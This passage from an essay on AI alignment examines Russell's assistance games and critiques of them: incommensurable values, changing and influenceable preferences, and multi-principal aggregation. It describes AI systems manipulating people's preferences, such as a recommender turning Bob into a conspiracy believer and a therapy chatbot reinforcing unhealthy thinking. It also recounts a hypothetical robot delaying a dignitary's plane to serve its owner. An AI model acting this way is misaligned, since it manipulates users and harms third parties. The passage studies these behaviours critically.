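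Russell's side can also ask where the standards get their authority. If Harriet, on reflection, wants an assistant that leaves the hardest choices to her, that is one of her preferences, and her complete reward function would include it. The critics answer that the people a system affects should negotiate its standards, and that where they haven't, the system should follow standards they would agree to. But nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement, and Harriet can't watch two movies of her future, so both sides depend on a judgment about what people would say in ideal conditions. The critics' version has one clear advantage, because people can read a standard, argue about it and change it.

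*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri 2026, first released in December 2025) criticizes assistance games by name on similar grounds. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Spizzirri starts from Hume's gap between facts and values. Assistance games get around this gap by assuming that the person has a utility function and using her behavior to estimate it. Spizzirri calls that assumption "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice." He then argues that it is false, relying on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure.

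His third argument is that advanced AI changes what people's values mean. Suppose engineers build an assistant to act only with its user's consent, which they take to mean her explicit approval. Once the assistant becomes close to her, she approves things she would have refused from a stranger. Her approval no longer shows what it used to, and nobody had thought to distinguish the two kinds of consent when the engineers wrote the rule.

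Spizzirri argues that the trap occurs when a specification stops changing in response to the people it governs. Assistance games are less vulnerable to this objection than he allows, because Robbie keeps learning from Harriet. But the list of possible reward functions stays fixed, as does the assumption that one of them is hers. Spizzirri also relies on Berlin too quickly, since Berlin's pluralism is influential but not established. He objects that a machine with several incommensurable goals must still pick one action, so it must either weigh the goals against one another or choose arbitrarily. But people face the same difficulty whenever freedom and safety conflict, and we don't conclude that they have no values to act on.

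### Which self, and when

*Human Compatible* discusses two further doubts about whether a person has a single set of preferences. One comes from Daniel Kahneman, who argued that each person has an experiencing self and a remembering self that want different things. In his experiment, people held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds at 15 degrees, which is still unpleasant. When asked which trial they would repeat, the great majority chose the longer one.

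If we score each second at 14 degrees as −10 and each second at 15 degrees as −9, the short trial totals −600 and the long one −870, so the experiencing self should choose the short one. The remembering self judges mainly by the worst moment and the end, so it chooses the long trial, which is equally bad at its worst but ends less badly. Kahneman called this a mistake, but he also wrote that no theory of well-being can ignore what people want.

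Russell answers here as he does about the formal game, that a person's preferences need not be a sum over moments. A wedding day can matter to someone for decades because she remembers it, and her remembering self is probably the better judge of what she will remember. This doesn't settle whether Robbie should let Harriet choose the longer trial.

The other doubt is whether preferences stay the same over time. Russell separates preference *update*, in which Harriet learns more about what she already prefers, from preference *change*, in which something other than evidence alters what she prefers. Trying durian is an update, while brain surgery could cause a change. Updates fit easily into an assistance game because Robbie and Harriet can both learn about the same θ.

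Changes in preferences raise two problems. First, it isn't clear whether Harriet's earlier or later preferences should count. This dilemma arises in medicine, because people's wishes about treatment often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. Second, there seems to be no rational basis for choosing to change one's preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B, she has no reason to undergo something that will make her choose B. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and follow the preferences he had before he heard the Sirens, not the ones he would have afterward.

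Machines can exploit such changes. Russell argues that content-selection algorithms on social media learned to change users into people whose clicks were easier to predict. He rejects a ban on influencing preferences, because any useful robot would break it. He suggests that machines should learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how their preferences may change. Many people would accept changes that came from travel, debate or thinking about their lives. He calls such processes *preference-neutral*, because people can't predict which way the processes will shift their preferences.

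As Russell recognizes, it is not enough for an influence on preferences to be neutral, since hitting oneself on the head may be neutral too. Meta-preferences are the program's best reply to the problem of changing preferences because they let the person decide which influences are legitimate, but the influences that change her preferences can also change her meta-preferences.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

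Five years after the book, Russell and four Berkeley colleagues examined the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024). They extended the standard model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the machine does.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob values each showing at −100, and Bob the believer values it at +100. Suppose both value doing nothing at 0 and the interaction lasts ten steps.

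| Whose judgment counts | Always show them | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step, starting as his original self | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| The original Bob throughout | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he ends up | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he starts, if he starts as a believer | 1,000 | 0 |

A machine that maximizes Bob's satisfaction summed across steps turns him into a believer, because nine good steps outweigh the bad first one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time effectively maximize this total. A machine that judges every step by the preferences Bob ends up with also turns him into a believer.

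Holding the machine to Bob's initial preferences protects the original Bob, as it protected Ulysses. But if Bob is already a believer when the machine starts learning, the machine will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which a therapy chatbot learns what a user named Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

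Russell wrote that his three principles handle change naturally, because machines would serve the current preferences of people alive now. This could mean satisfying Bob at each step, in which case the machine converts him. It could also mean planning the whole future around what Bob wants today and revising the plan whenever his preferences change. That machine would not convert Bob, but if a friend did, it would start working to keep him converted.

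Most people would side with the original Bob, but the payoffs don't justify that choice. Suppose the machine nags Harriet to go swimming. She hates swimming at first and then loves it, but loses interest whenever the nagging stops. Many people would now side with the later Harriet, even though the payoffs are the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their own examples, and conclude that the formal structure sometimes doesn't determine the right target.

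They compared eight possible targets, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Every target either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many settings the machine could only do nothing. Even doing nothing has an effect in Bob's case, since it turns a believer back into his original self. Shortening the period over which the machine plans helps somewhat, but it can create other incentives to influence people.

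This threatens the aim more than incomplete preferences do. A machine that knew both of Bob's reward functions exactly would still not know which to serve, and learning can't answer that question. Treating Bob's state of mind as part of the world could restore a single function, but someone would then have to decide how to score each state. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose preferences change, without any theory of what is best for them, and mostly do it acceptably. If machines could do the same, they would serve Harriet well without maximizing anything that could reasonably be called her complete preferences.

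### Many people at once

*Human Compatible* begins with the simplest answer to conflicts between people: the robot Robbie should serve only its owner, Harriet. When Harriet discovers that she has booked a meeting with the secretary-general on the evening of her wedding anniversary, Robbie solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell thinks laws wouldn't stop this, because a loyal robot with a selfish owner would look for loopholes or break the rules without getting caught.

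A robot that weighed everyone equally would instead neglect its owner. For example, Harriet comes home hungry and Robbie tells her it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell expects that Robbie will need some special loyalty to Harriet, or that society will have to pay her for its time.

He nevertheless favors adding up people's preferences, relying on the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that, under fairly weak conditions, an agent acting for a group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and he argued that an impartial agent should weight everyone equally. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose Alice wants to go to the movies and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Both will accept a plan to see a movie if it rains and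 go to the beach if it doesn't. When beliefs differ, the weights must shift over time toward the people whose predictions come true.

The sum also requires a common scale. Alice would give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick whether she values them at +1 and −1 or at +1,000 and −1,000. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons concluded that nobody can compare different people's feelings. Russell suspects that people's scales usually don't differ by very large factors, and that machines could estimate them from brain activity, or from how many minutes of waiting people would accept in exchange. This is reasonable for pinpricks, but it adds another normative assumption on which the aim of serving everyone depends.

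Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that Harsanyi's theorem also presupposes a complete utility function for each person. They add that no computer could feasibly optimize the combined preferences of humanity. They also argue that no company or government with a realistic chance of building such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. They prefer many AI systems that serve different people within agreed limits. People who disagree about almost everything can still agree on some rules, but they may not agree on enough of them.

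Even if everyone had complete, fixed and comparable preferences, they might not reveal them honestly. In an ordinary assistance game, Harriet has no reason to mislead Robbie, because they share a payoff. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people, each of whom wants the robot to favor her.

Suppose Alice likes a room at 20 degrees and Bob likes it at 24, and each loses 1 unit of comfort per day for every degree of difference. Each first lives alone for ten days and sets the thermostat while Robbie watches. They then share a room for thirty days, and Robbie sets the thermostat midway between the two temperatures they chose. If both chose the temperatures they like, Robbie chooses 22 degrees and Alice loses 60 units. If she instead spends her ten days at 16 degrees, she loses 40 units then, but Robbie chooses 20 degrees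 and she loses nothing afterward. By misleading Robbie, she loses 20 fewer units in total, while Bob loses 60 more.

Fickinger and colleagues adapt a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. They assume that the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterward, and that the robot's rule involves no chance. Under these assumptions, each person has a best way to act regardless of what the others do only if the rule allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. They also looked for ways to manipulate a common form of inverse reinforcement learning in a simulated grid world. One simulated person did best by acting on her true preferences when the other person cared about something she also valued. When he cared only about something worthless to her, she did better by taking a misleading route.

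People have less reason to mislead the robot when they have to live with the results of their demonstrations. If Alice and Bob each spent twenty days alone, pretending to like 16 degrees would lose Alice 80 units and save her only 60. Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, prove more generally that if people obtain a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions, each does best by working honestly, and the robot can learn everyone's preferences without making one person a dictator or limiting the outcomes to two.

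Dishonesty is a problem for the formal model, which assumes that people and machines cooperate. It doesn't count against the aim of inferring human preferences, since elections and taxes face the same problem and people still use them. But the proposed solution works only while people do much of the work themselves. In the thermostat example, Alice has to live alone for at least half as many days as Robbie later controls the room. People would have little to lose by misleading a machine that did nearly all the work.
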